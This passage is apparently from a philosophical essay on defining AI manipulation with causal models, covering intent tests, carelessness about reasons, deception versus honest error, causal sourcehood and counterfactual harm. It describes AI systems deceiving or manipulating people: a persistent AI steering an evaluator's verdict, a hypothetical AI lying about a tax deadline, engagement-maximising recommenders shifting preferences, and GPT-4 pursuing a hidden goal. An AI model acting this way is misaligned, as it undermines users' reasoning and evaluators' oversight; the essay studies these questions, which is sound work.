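Side effects remain unintended even when the agent knows about them. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have reason to burn the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Lawyers sometimes use a wider notion, indirect intent, that includes almost certain side effects. The choice between these notions also matters for manipulation. If an AI's confident tone makes evaluators doubt their own competence, but this doubt doesn't influence their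 verdicts, the AI doesn't intend the doubt in the narrow sense, however often it occurs.

### Two recommenders with the same intention

In the main version of the example, where nobody falls asleep, two policies earn the recommender the full reward of 1. The helpful policy always matches the user's taste for comedy or drama, and the addictive policy always offers addictive content.

Each of the two policies can be compared with one that offers everyone comedy, which earns only 0.5 because users who prefer drama don't watch. If those users were certain to watch anyway, the comedy policy would earn 1 and be just as good, so a recommender with either of the two policies intends them to watch. If the alternative is a policy that always offers the wrong genre, the recommender intends every user to watch. Comparing the two policies with each other shows no intention, because they already earn the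 same without any outcome being guaranteed.

Intent alone therefore can't separate the two policies, whichever alternative we choose. Replacing the user with one who isn't tempted does separate them, since the helpful policy then earns 1 and the addictive policy earns 0, but this result depends on our choice of what to remove from the user. If we instead imagine a user who has lost interest in both comedy and drama and watches only addictive content, the scores are reversed. The original test is the right one only if we regard temptation as a weakness and taste as a good reason to watch. Most people would agree, but the equations contain no such distinction.

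Response incentives offer another way to describe the difference. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if setting that variable to some value would change the AI's decision, and that a response incentive exists when every optimal policy responds. This concerns the AI's decision, whereas a response condition concerns the evaluator's verdict. The helpful policy responds to the user's taste and the addictive policy ignores it. Because the original user can be tempted, the recommender can do equally well without knowing the user's taste, so it has no response incentive on taste. With a user who isn't tempted, matching the user's taste is the only optimal policy, so the incentive appears.

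This is still not enough to define manipulation. A recommender could follow someone's taste closely in order to offer the kind of drama they will find hardest to stop watching.

### Testing for intent from the outside

Applying the definition directly requires knowing what the AI is trying to achieve and how it represents the world. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that doesn't require this knowledge. We make an outcome certain and see whether the AI acts differently. If so, it intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an AI that adapts optimally to every change in its situation and departs from the alternative policy only when it does strictly better by departing.

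One of their examples is an AI trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin. During training, the coin earned the reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later placed it directly in front of the AI, the AI still ran past it to the end. Getting the coin therefore can't have been a sufficient reason for running there. An AI trained on levels with coins in many places did change its route when the coin was moved. The example is a good reason not to infer an AI's intentions from its reward alone.

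Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was given the goal of making the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but carried on when the user mentioned an apple.

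The test went wrong in a third case. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user asked again and added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional.

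An intervention should change one variable, but a sentence added to a prompt can change several. A test for manipulation would have the same problem. Suppose we tell an AI that the evaluator has already accepted its answer, and its tone becomes less confident. It may have been using the tone to win acceptance, or it may just have seen no need for a full reply. We could learn more by also rewording the information, and by adding an unrelated sentence of the same length as a control. Ward and colleagues' conversations demonstrate an idea, and it would be unwise to draw conclusions from them about GPT-4's general character, let alone about newer models.

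An earlier study, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), used a causal test of intent during training. It turned the formal definition of deception that Ward and three colleagues had proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) into an automatic check. One player, the signaller, deceives another if the signaller intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the signaller doesn't share that belief.

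In the first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and can defend or retreat. The other player can't see the signaller's type and attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding an attack and another 1 for acting according to type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 by bluffing and 1 by retreating. If the other player were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would earn 3 by retreating, so the bluffer intends to prevent the attack. With the check in place, the signaller learned the best honest policy.

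It did so in a second game too, where the signaller knows a number and the other player bets on it. The signaller earns something when the bet is right but could occasionally earn more by misreporting the number. An honest signaller also intends to influence the bet, compared with one that reports at random. Honest and deceptive signallers therefore both satisfy the intent clause here, so the clauses about belief have to distinguish them. Both games are tiny, and the check goes through every possible setting, which would quickly become impractical in anything like a conversation.

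### Manipulating without meaning to

These definitions all concern an intention to bring something about. Some philosophers have a more specific intention in mind, such as leading the other person astray. Marcia Baron thinks this is too much to require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. Manipulators needn't be aware of this aim.

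Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks don't pay her enough attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but without consciously intending to. Manne suggests that people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks that manipulation requires conscious intent can reply that Joan is only difficult, not manipulative. But they would then also have to exclude many small children and habitual manipulators, who seem able to manipulate others without any elaborate plan.

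The causal definitions apply quite easily to Joan's case because they don't mention consciousness. If she wouldn't send the presents to relatives who already felt guilty, she intends the guilt in Ward and colleagues' sense, whatever she tells herself. This is an advantage when we study an AI, because we can run the test without first deciding whether the AI has a mind.

The encyclopedia discusses an algorithm that tries out notifications and page designs and keeps whatever increases engagement. Some of its choices might look just like manipulation if a person had made them. One could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that it always does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, but few people will like either answer. Others say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". One could also blame the designers for not taking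 enough care. Klenk holds that the algorithm itself can manipulate.

### Carelessness as a selection condition

In his 2021 paper, Klenk defines manipulative action as aiming to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method *m*, while disregarding whether *m* reveals to them any reasons they may have for doing so. He sums up the manipulator's thinking as "I would have chosen *m* even if it did not reveal your reasons".

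The definition concerns the method, not the manipulator's goodwill. A parent may care whether a child has good reasons to go to bed and still use whatever gets the child upstairs fastest. Klenk counts this as manipulation but thinks it is often permissible.

A causal definition of intent can supply the first part, since we can ask whether the AI intends the evaluator to accept. For the second part, let Q(m) be 1 if method m reveals reasons to the evaluator and 0 if it doesn't. The AI is careless about m if

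P(AI chooses m | do(Q(m) = 1)) = P(AI chooses m | do(Q(m) = 0))

where we keep the probability that m leads to acceptance the same on both sides. Klenk notes that his account lends itself to a counterfactual analysis, but this particular formula is only one way to write it down.

We have to keep acceptance fixed because revealing reasons often helps to persuade people. Suppose the AI can support its answer with a derivation, which 50% of evaluators accept, or with a comparison to a published experiment, which 45% accept. Both reveal reasons, so the AI uses the derivation. Now suppose the derivation contains an error. If evaluators would notice it and reject the answer, even an AI that chose messages only for acceptance would switch to the experiment. To test whether the AI aims to reveal reasons for their own sake, we need an error that evaluators won't notice. An AI that aims only for acceptance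 will then keep using the derivation.

Let λ be the value an AI places on revealing reasons, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1. With the hidden error, the derivation is worth 0.5 to the AI and the experiment 0.45 + λ, so it switches to the experiment only if λ exceeds 0.05. An AI with a λ of 0.01 cares a little, but this test would classify it as careless. Care seems to come in degrees, measured by how much acceptance an AI will give up to reveal reasons. Klenk, by contrast, holds that an action either is manipulative or isn't, and that only its wrongness comes in degrees.

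This condition gives the right result for Klenk's politician, who offers voters good arguments for protecting the environment because they win votes. If equally persuasive bad arguments had been available in place of the good ones, the politician would have used those. The condition also helps with the recommenders. The user's taste is a reason to watch, and the helpful policy follows it even though addictive content would earn just as much.

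However, the condition is broad. If an AI's reward depends only on acceptance, then revealing reasons can affect the reward only through acceptance. Every optimal policy is therefore careless, apart from how it breaks ties. This is true even of an AI that has only ever sent sound derivations, because those happened to persuade its evaluators. Klenk accepts a similar consequence for commerce, where sellers rarely aim to reveal their customers' reasons, but replies that manipulation isn't always objectionable.

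This reply is consistent, but it makes the word less useful to someone who wants to know which AIs to worry about. I put more weight on the condition as a warning about training. An AI that is rewarded only for approval has no reason to prefer a sound derivation to an equally convincing fake, and it may have behaved well so far because its evaluators could tell the difference. But an actual AI may not be optimal for its reward, just as the one in CoinRun wasn't, and it might have learned to care about reasons from the people whose writing it imitates, so we would have to test the AI itself.

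The condition also requires a view of what counts as revealing a reason. A confident tone reveals one if the AI sounds confident mainly when it is right, and a moving photograph might reveal one too. Klenk allows that people can have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings, so Q can't simply mean that the evaluator stopped to think. Someone has to set the value of Q for each method without guidance from the causal model.

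### Honest mistakes

Carelessness is still a feature of how an AI chooses its message. Some recent definitions leave out how the AI chooses as well. Tarsney's, for example, compares people's beliefs and choices with those they would endorse if they were well informed. Thormann objects in a working paper, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, that such definitions can't distinguish deception from error.

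In his example, Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. It is Monday, so John laughs at her. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe her. She has moved John away from the belief he would have endorsed with all the relevant information, so her statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition. It also fits Leonard Dung's definition, on which something can deceive if it can cause false beliefs by behaviour that occurs because those beliefs serve its goals. John's false belief serves Mary's goal of not being mocked. But most of us would say that she made a mistake.

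Thormann describes a similar case involving a language model. People on several internet forums claim that there is a seahorse emoji, although there isn't one. A model trained on those forums represents the claim as true, the same way it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks for a source, the model links to a forum and convinces them.

A causal test of intent doesn't distinguish Mary from a liar either. If John had already believed that it was Tuesday, she wouldn't have shown him the phone, so she intends him to believe it. A liar who showed him the same phone would have the same intention. Mary and the liar differ in what they believe, which is why Ward and colleagues' definition of deception includes a clause about belief.

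Thormann's solution is to generalise belief and desire. Together, these states cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system "desires" if what it "believes" is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A thermostat, unlike a table, qualifies in a very limited way because its temperature reading and its target can vary independently. Strategic deception requires much more, since the deceiver must "desire" that someone have a false belief, "believe" that its behaviour will produce that belief, and "believe" the opposite itself.

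This is a reasonable way to avoid arguing about whether AIs really have minds. It is less clear that it counts against Tarsney, who set out to define deceptive statements, and Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney and Dung weren't trying to define strategic deception. The user who wanted a seahorse emoji was misled either way. Thormann agrees with Tarsney that a persuasive AI can be dangerous whatever its mental states, but argues that a system that tracks its listeners' beliefs can adapt its deception to each of them and is therefore more likely to succeed.

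Both points seem right, but they matter for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know whether it is misleading, while someone deciding how to fix the AI needs to know why it gave that answer. One way to find out why is to correct the AI's information and see whether the answer changes. Mary would put the phone away if she learned that it was Monday, but a liar would keep holding it up.

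## Control from outside: when the AI's aim explains the verdict better than the evaluator's own reasons

Another account, from the debate about free will, concerns whether the AI's reasons for sending a message explain the evaluator's verdict better than her own reasons do. Unlike the other accounts, it was a claim about causal models from the start.

### The manipulation argument

Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes a professor who wants a talented student, Beth, to give up her hobbies and spend all her time studying. After failing to convince her, the professor has neuroscientists secretly change what she cares about. Beth is surprised to find she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned, but she weighs the reasons on both sides and stays to study.

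Philosophers use such cases to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and morally responsible even if determinism is true, so that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In a version by Alfred Mele, Danny finds a wallet containing $500, thinks about returning it, and keeps the money. Manny lives exactly the same life and makes the same decision for the same reasons. But thirty years earlier the goddess Diana assembled the zygote he grew from, precisely so that he would keep this money. The argument then has three steps:

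1. Manny isn't free or morally responsible when he keeps the money.
2. There is no relevant difference between Manny and Danny, since events before Danny's birth also settled what he would do.
3. So Danny isn't free or responsible either, and nor is anyone else in a deterministic world.

Compatibilists can give a "hard-line" reply, which rejects the first step, or a "soft-line" reply, which rejects the second.

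These manipulators do far more than a flatterer could. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* discusses another of Mele's cases, in which psychologists replace the values of Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, with those of a killer while she sleeps. She murders a neighbour the next day. Everyday manipulators must work with the values their targets already hold, and they often fail. The debate is also about whether the victim is responsible, which is a different question from whether the influence was manipulative. A rater who falls for flattery may have been manipulated and still be to blame for a careless verdict.

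Manny is still a useful case because he reasons exactly as well as Danny does. If Diana's influence on him is objectionable, a fault in his deliberation can't explain why.

### The causal source of an action

In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a soft-line reply based on interventions. Suppose X and W are both causes of an outcome Y, and C stands for the background conditions. According to their definition, which Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, quote in full, X has a stronger "causal invariance relation" to Y than W does if

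1. with C fixed, the relation between X and Y predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the relation between W and Y does under interventions on W, and
2. the relation between X and Y predicts Y across a wider range of relevant changes to C.

Tierney and Glick call the first property reliability and the second stability. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, illustrate reliability with a world-class darts player, whose dart lands wherever she decides to aim it. To illustrate stability, they compare two people who die of gunshot wounds with no medical help nearby, one shot in the heart and the other in the leg. Help would probably have saved the person shot in the leg but not the one shot in the heart, so the shot to the heart has the more stable relation to death.

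The *causal source* of an event is the cause with the strongest invariance relation to it, and ties are possible. Deery and Nahmias hold that people are fully free and responsible only if the causal source of their action is in their own psychology.

This distinguishes Manny from Danny. Suppose each has just decided to keep the money when he gets a message from his sister, who has landed on Mars. Danny is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks away. Manny would do the same if nobody had planned for the message. But Diana would have foreseen it and designed his zygote differently so that he still stole the money. Her decision therefore predicts the theft in circumstances where Manny's doesn't. If she had wanted him to return the wallet, he would have. Nobody controls Danny in this way, so the causal source of his theft is his own decision.

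Torek adds in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* that Diana's control doesn't depend on how her victim deliberates. If different considerations had moved him, she could have used those instead.

### An AI that keeps trying

Deery and Nahmias wrote about free will and not about AI, so the application that follows is our own.

Diana has to plan everything thirty years in advance. In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that nobody could do this in a universe with laws like ours. Information can't travel faster than light, so a planner couldn't know about every event that might later interfere. An AI in a conversation needs much less foresight, because it can see that one message has failed and try another. It resembles the manipulators Gideon Yaffe discusses, who monitor their victims and put them back on course if they stray. De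 Marco and Cyr report that Yaffe thinks such manipulators limit our options in a way that neutral causes don't.

Suppose an AI aims to get an answer either accepted or rejected. It can send up to eight messages, each adapted to what the evaluator has said so far, and it stops as soon as she gives the verdict it aims for. If it aims for acceptance, each message succeeds with probability 0.4 if she started out sceptical, 0.6 if she was undecided and 0.8 if she was favourable. If it aims for rejection, the probabilities for sceptical and favourable evaluators are swapped. The table gives the probability that she ends up accepting.

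| Messages allowed | AI's aim | Sceptical at first | Undecided at first | Favourable at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Acceptance | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| One | Rejection | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Up to eight | Acceptance | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Up to eight | Rejection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

With one message, changing the evaluator's starting view from sceptical to favourable raises acceptance by 0.40, while changing the AI's aim alters it by 0.20. With two messages, the AI's aim already has the larger effect, at least 0.60 compared with 0.32 for her starting view. With eight messages, the effect of the AI's aim is at least 0.98 and that of her starting view is about 0.02.

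Deery and Nahmias compare Diana's decision with Manny's decision, which comes before the theft. A verdict is itself a decision, and the evaluator's final judgement trivially predicts it. We therefore have to depart from their comparison and use something earlier, such as her starting view or a judgement she makes along the way. Suppose a sceptical evaluator accepts after the third message, and we intervene to make her reject the answer at that point. The AI has five messages left, so she accepts anyway with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92.

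The model overestimates the AI's chance of success, because someone who has rejected seven messages is probably stubborn, and the eighth is less likely to work than the first. The AI models that Jones and colleagues studied often failed to persuade people of false answers, so their aim was far from determining the verdict.

The condition is a response condition because it compares how the verdict responds to two variables, regardless of the path by which they affect it. It also needs an outside standard for which changes are "relevant". If we included evaluators who never change their minds about anything, no AI would count as the source of their verdicts.

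A further problem arises if the first message succeeds. Suppose it contains a sound derivation, and the evaluator accepts the answer because she follows it. The AI would have turned to flattery if the derivation had failed to persuade her. Harry Frankfurt described similar cases, in which a neuroscientist stands ready to make someone choose a certain way but doesn't intervene, because the person makes that choice unprompted. Many philosophers think the person is responsible for the choice.

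Deery and Nahmias say that a neuroscientist who does nothing isn't an actual cause of the choice, and so can't be its source. De Marco and Cyr doubt that this reply is enough, since the neuroscientist's decision to *ensure* the choice does seem stably and reliably related to it. The reply is even harder to apply to the AI, which did send the first message. The AI's aim is therefore a cause of the verdict, and a highly invariant one, even though nothing went wrong in the conversation. Causal sourcehood seems better suited to describing how much control an AI's policy gives it than to judging a particular exchange.

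### When reliability and stability conflict

Tierney and Glick object that the two conditions can favour different causes. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday evening and does so. The assassin's decision is more reliably related to the murder, because she could have chosen many other days and methods, and each would have led to a corresponding murder. The boss could decide only whether to hire someone, and whom.

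But the boss's decision is more stably related to the murder. An assassin killing for fun might give up if she caught a cold, whereas a hired one would probably carry on. If she failed, the boss could hire another.

The definition doesn't specify how to weigh the two properties. If a source must be the strongest in both, neither the boss nor the assassin is the source, so neither can be responsible for the murder. If we give priority to reliability, the boss is not responsible, and if we give priority to stability, the assassin is not.

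It seems more natural to say that being strongest in either respect is enough to be a source, which makes both of them sources. But Manny's decision is as reliably related to his theft as Diana's is, so he would be a source too, and the difference between him and Danny would disappear. Treating sourcehood as a matter of degree has the same result, because Manny's decision is related to his theft exactly as Danny's is to his, so they would be sources to the same degree.

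Tierney and Glick also consider the reply that the assassin's decision already includes the fact that the boss hired her. Her decision would then be at least as stable as his and more reliable, so the boss would again be excluded. One could arrange the variables to avoid this result, but using a theory of responsibility to choose the model would be circular if we are supposed to use the model to determine who is responsible.

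I haven't found a convincing answer to this objection. Torek mentions it but doesn't settle it, and complains only that Deery and Nahmias shouldn't speak of "the" source, since several causes can tie for first place. De Marco and Cyr think the objection is serious and extend it to Sally. She chooses when and how to kill her neighbour, much as the assassin does, so even the psychologists who replaced her values might not be the source of the murder.

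The table avoids the conflict only because it gives the AI two possible aims and the evaluator two possible verdicts. The conflict returns if we add the developer who trained the AI to win acceptance. The AI can choose among thousands of messages, while the developer might choose only the aim. But if this AI failed, the developer could train another, just as the boss could hire another assassin. On the strict reading, neither the AI nor the developer would be the source.

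Usher's *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* (2018) offers a rival account, on which people are responsible for an effect if they are the earliest source of robust causation over it, through an action that serves their long-term interests. Usher compares control to a driver's ability to steer round an obstacle and still complete a turn. The developer would probably be responsible by this standard. But Tierney and Glick think stability, their term for something close to robust causation, is a poor guide to responsibility. They imagine a crash involving a distracted driver and a heavy truck whose driver was alert and careful. The truck's momentum might make the truck driver's behaviour the more stable cause, but only the distracted driver did anything wrong.

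They still think the account can tell us where to intervene. If a pothole is the most stable cause of a crash, filling it may be the best way to prevent another, even though nobody would blame the pothole. In the example of the AI with eight messages, changing the AI's aim would change nearly every verdict, while recruiting sceptical evaluators would achieve almost nothing.

### Luck and ordinary suggestions

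Causal sourcehood depends heavily on the manipulator's skill. De Marco and Cyr describe a novice neurosurgeon who tries to turn kind people into killers. He succeeds with his first subject, Nelida, by pure luck, and most of the others die during surgery. The operation on Nelida would also have failed if circumstances had been slightly different, so the causal source of her crime is her own decision. Yet she seems no more responsible for it than Sally is for hers.

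An AI limited to one message is in a similar position. The evaluator's starting view explains her verdict better than the AI's aim does, so the AI isn't the source of the verdict even if its message is pure flattery and happens to work. An AI can therefore manipulate an evaluator without being the causal source of her verdict.

The emphasis on skill does help with harmless influence. Robyn Repko Waller has proposed that people deserve less blame for an action if someone else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about. De Marco and Cyr object that this proposal would also reduce someone's blame for eating a snack that a friend suggested, and that it can't distinguish the friend from Diana. Deery and Nahmias can distinguish them because the friend can't ensure that the suggestion succeeds.

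### The honest expert

A physicist might argue only for correct answers and explain them well enough to persuade anyone. If an evaluator starts out sceptical, the physicist finds another derivation. Changing the evaluator's starting view therefore makes almost no difference to the verdict, just as with the persistent AI.

Whether the physicist is the source of the verdict depends on what would happen if we changed her aim. Suppose we make her argue for a wrong answer. If her success depends on having sound arguments, she will mostly fail, because there are none to find. In that case her aim doesn't control the verdict, and the evaluator's ability to recognise a good argument still helps determine it. But if she could defend a wrong answer just as persuasively, her aim determines the verdict and she counts as its source, even if she never chooses to defend one.

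It would be strange to say that the second physicist manipulates everyone she teaches. Like the careful truck driver, she has a very stable influence on what happens and has done nothing wrong. So causal sourcehood is not sufficient for manipulation either.

Adding the truth to the model as a cause of the aim separates the physicist from the persistent AI, but the physicist is still the source of the verdicts. She aims for acceptance if the answer is right and rejection if it is wrong, so evaluators' verdicts track the truth, whereas an AI that always aims for acceptance gets right and wrong answers accepted equally often. If the physicist became dishonest, verdicts would stop following the truth but continue to follow her aim, so her aim is still the more stable cause. Only the reason-tracking test identifies the persistent AI as the problem.

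Even so, a developer has reason to care about sourcehood when the expert is honest. If the physicist can persuade anyone of whatever she believes, the developer can't rely on evaluators to catch her honest mistakes.

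## Harm: comparison with what would have happened otherwise

An AI can control someone's verdict and still benefit them. But people who complain of manipulation often do so because it left them worse off, and some definitions of manipulation require harm. To include harm in a causal model, we need to decide what counts as being worse off and what to compare the person's actual situation with.

### The counterfactual definition

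Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn a common philosophical definition of harm into a formula for AI systems. An action harms a person, on this definition, if she would have been better off on balance had the agent not taken it. They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Patients survive equally often with either treatment, but one in ten of those given the risky treatment die when they would have survived untreated, which never happens with the gentle one.

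For an AI's message, let m be the message, m₀ the default we compare it with, and y what actually happens to the person. Y(m₀) is what would have happened to her under the default, and w measures how well off she is. In a given context, the harm is

h(m, y) = Σ P(Y(m₀) = y* | m, y) × max{0, w(m₀, y*) − w(m, y)}

where the sum covers every outcome y* that she might have had. The maximum excludes outcomes that would have been no better for her. Swapping the two w terms gives the benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected wellbeing between the message and the default.

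The probability in this formula is causal. The structural equations determine it, given the person's actual outcome as evidence about her. They don't determine w and m₀, which have to be specified separately. Richens and colleagues base w on the person's own preferences, so it doesn't matter what the AI or its developer wants, but someone still has to find out what the person's preferences are.

The causal part is also hard to measure. Suppose a randomised trial found that 80% of patients survive with the risky treatment and 50% without it. The share of all patients who die from the treatment but would have lived without it could then be anywhere from zero to 20%. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses a similar problem for experts who make predictions with a system's help. Its goal is to find settings that keep average harm,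 compared with predicting alone, below a chosen limit, and it shows that under certain assumptions we can at least bound this harm.

Richens and colleagues prove that training an AI on ratings that penalise harmful answers can't, in general, replace these calculations. Their proof covers any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Under fairly weak assumptions, for each such objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an AI that maximises the objective may do needless harm, even if the developer retrains the AI. Harm is needless if another action would do less harm and be at least as good for the user overall. This is a worst-case result, and such changes might be rare in practice.

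### Four baselines

Suppose a user follows an election with the help of an AI. The proportion of her beliefs about the candidates that are true is 0.60 at the start of the campaign and 0.55 a month later. Without the AI, false rumours would have lowered it to 0.50. The AI has harmed her if the baseline is her earlier self, but helped her if the baseline is how she would have been without it. The table adds two other baselines, also with invented numbers.

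| Baseline | Accuracy under the baseline | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs before the campaign | 0.60 | 0.05 worse |
| No AI | 0.50 | 0.05 better |
| A default policy of plain answers with sources | 0.58 | 0.03 worse |
| Estimated natural change | 0.53 | 0.02 better |

People could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about whether the AI harmed her.

A person's earlier beliefs are the easiest baseline to measure, but using them holds the AI responsible for belief changes caused by rumours it had nothing to do with. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people change anyway, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed.

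Comparing what happened to her with what would have happened without the AI separates its influence from everything else. But there are many possible comparisons, since without it she might have asked a rival company's chatbot or ignored the election altogether. This baseline is also very lenient. The AI that reported one passing check out of eight was slightly more useful than an AI that reported none, but few people would consider that a good defence of it.

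We can avoid this leniency by using a better policy as the default. Richens and colleagues argue that the right default depends on the question. Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping golf clubs she might have given him, but a shop assistant does harm him by withholding clubs he has paid for. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) make a similar point about a customer who doesn't leave a tip. This plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips, but not one in a country where nobody expects them, even though the causal structure is the same.

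Beckers and colleagues prefer a default level of wellbeing to a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm, because the doctor took that action. Richens and colleagues would instead compare the treatment with no treatment, since we want to know what the medicine did. Either approach works here once someone has chosen a suitable default. For AI advice, the most reasonable default seems to be what the user is entitled to expect. If she is entitled to plain answers with sources, the AI harmed her slightly.

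The last row is based on an idea in Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They compare a recommender's effect on preferences with "natural" change, ideally defined as how preferences would develop if people could take in all the available content. Nobody can do this, so they use a recommender that shows random content as a stand-in.

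In their simulation, a recommender that maximised long-term engagement pushed users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. It scored 7.49 for engagement, but its recommendations scored −1.09 when judged by the preferences the same users would have had with random content, and −0.08 when judged by their original preferences. When the researchers added these two scores to the recommender's objective, engagement fell to 5.28 and the other scores rose to 4.57 and 6.21. The researchers had designed the simulation so that the recommender would gain by changing people, so the results provide little evidence about how much real recommenders change people.

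Natural change also isn't always good. Carroll and colleagues raise the case of users who would have become more polarised without the system. An AI that kept someone from drifting into a conspiracy theory would do badly by this measure. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues flag large departures from natural change for investigation and penalise them in training as a precaution, but they accept that some of the recommenders they penalise may be safe. Treating departures this way is more defensible than calling every one harmful.

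### Who is worse off?

Even with an agreed baseline, an average doesn't show how many people the AI made worse off. Suppose the figures 0.55 and 0.50 describe 100 users with one belief each, so that 55 are right with the AI and 50 would have been right without it. The AI might have corrected five people and misled nobody, or it might have corrected 50 and misled 45. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the proportion of people who do worse the harm rate, and notes that it can be large even when an action is better on average. If all 100 beliefs belong to one person, her gains can offset her losses, leaving her better off on balance in both cases.

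Counting the people who do worse can also lead to inconsistent rankings. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine trials of two tuberculosis treatments. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. Similarly, if a company compares each version of its AI only with the previous one, every update might leave most users better off while the latest version leaves most of them worse off than they would be with no AI.

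Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead. But their cycle arises because the definition they criticise counts how many people do worse, not how much worse they do, whereas the formula above includes the size of each loss. If the company accepts an update only when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, perhaps giving extra weight to harm, expected wellbeing rises with every update, so the updates cannot form a cycle.

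### Harmless manipulation and harmful honesty

The European Union bans manipulative AI only where significant harm results or is likely. A definition of manipulation need not require harm too, since a legal threshold can differ from the ordinary concept.

Carroll and colleagues suggest organ donation as a possible case of beneficial manipulation. Many more people are registered as donors if they have to opt out than if they have to opt in, largely because changing a default takes effort. For a less debatable case, suppose an AI knows that a user always files her tax return late and pays a fine. It tells her that the return is due a week earlier than it is. She files on time and is glad to have saved the money. She is better off than if the AI had told her the truth or said nothing, so by the formula she is not harmed. But the AI lied to her to control what she did, and it seems natural to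 call this manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that pointing out that a paternalistic nudge benefits people doesn't settle whether it is wrongfully manipulative. Few people, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target.

Barnhill's definition handles this better, because it requires only that the influence typically or probably goes against the person's self-interest. We could represent this tendency by averaging h over many uses of a tactic, but the average depends on which uses we include. For example, false deadlines may well do more harm than good in general, but they may not if we include only those given to people who are about to miss a real deadline.

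Honest persuasion can also do harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that gives good reasons to eat more healthily to someone who then develops an eating disorder. In another of its examples, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Both outcomes are much worse than if nobody had said anything, but neither case involves manipulation.

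Harm is therefore a poor test of whether an influence is manipulative. It is more useful for judging how bad the manipulation is, since harming the target presumably makes manipulation worse.

### Autonomy as the thing harmed

One reply is that the user given the false deadline still lost control over her own decision. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from how an AI persuades someone, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, though either can lead to outcome harm.

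*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses this distinction in its experiments. It measures process harm by how often the AI uses manipulative cues, and outcome harm by how much people change their beliefs or behaviour. Such changes can be for the better, so the second measure captures influence, which isn't always harmful. El-Sayed and colleagues had argued that reducing process harm would also prevent many bad outcomes. The experiments make this less certain, because the frequency of cues didn't consistently predict how much people changed.

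We could include autonomy in w. Suppose avoiding the fine adds 10 to the user's w and her loss of control subtracts c. The AI then harms her on balance only if c is greater than 10, and a lie that saved her a fortune would almost never be harmful. Defenders of process harm would probably object to weighing the two against each other, because they mean that manipulation is harmful in one respect, whatever else it does. To capture their claim, we should apply the formula to autonomy alone.

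This makes every case of manipulation harmful by definition, so requiring harm doesn't rule anything out. We also can't tell whether the lie reduced the user's autonomy until we know what counts as subverting someone's reasoning, which is what we needed a definition of manipulation for.

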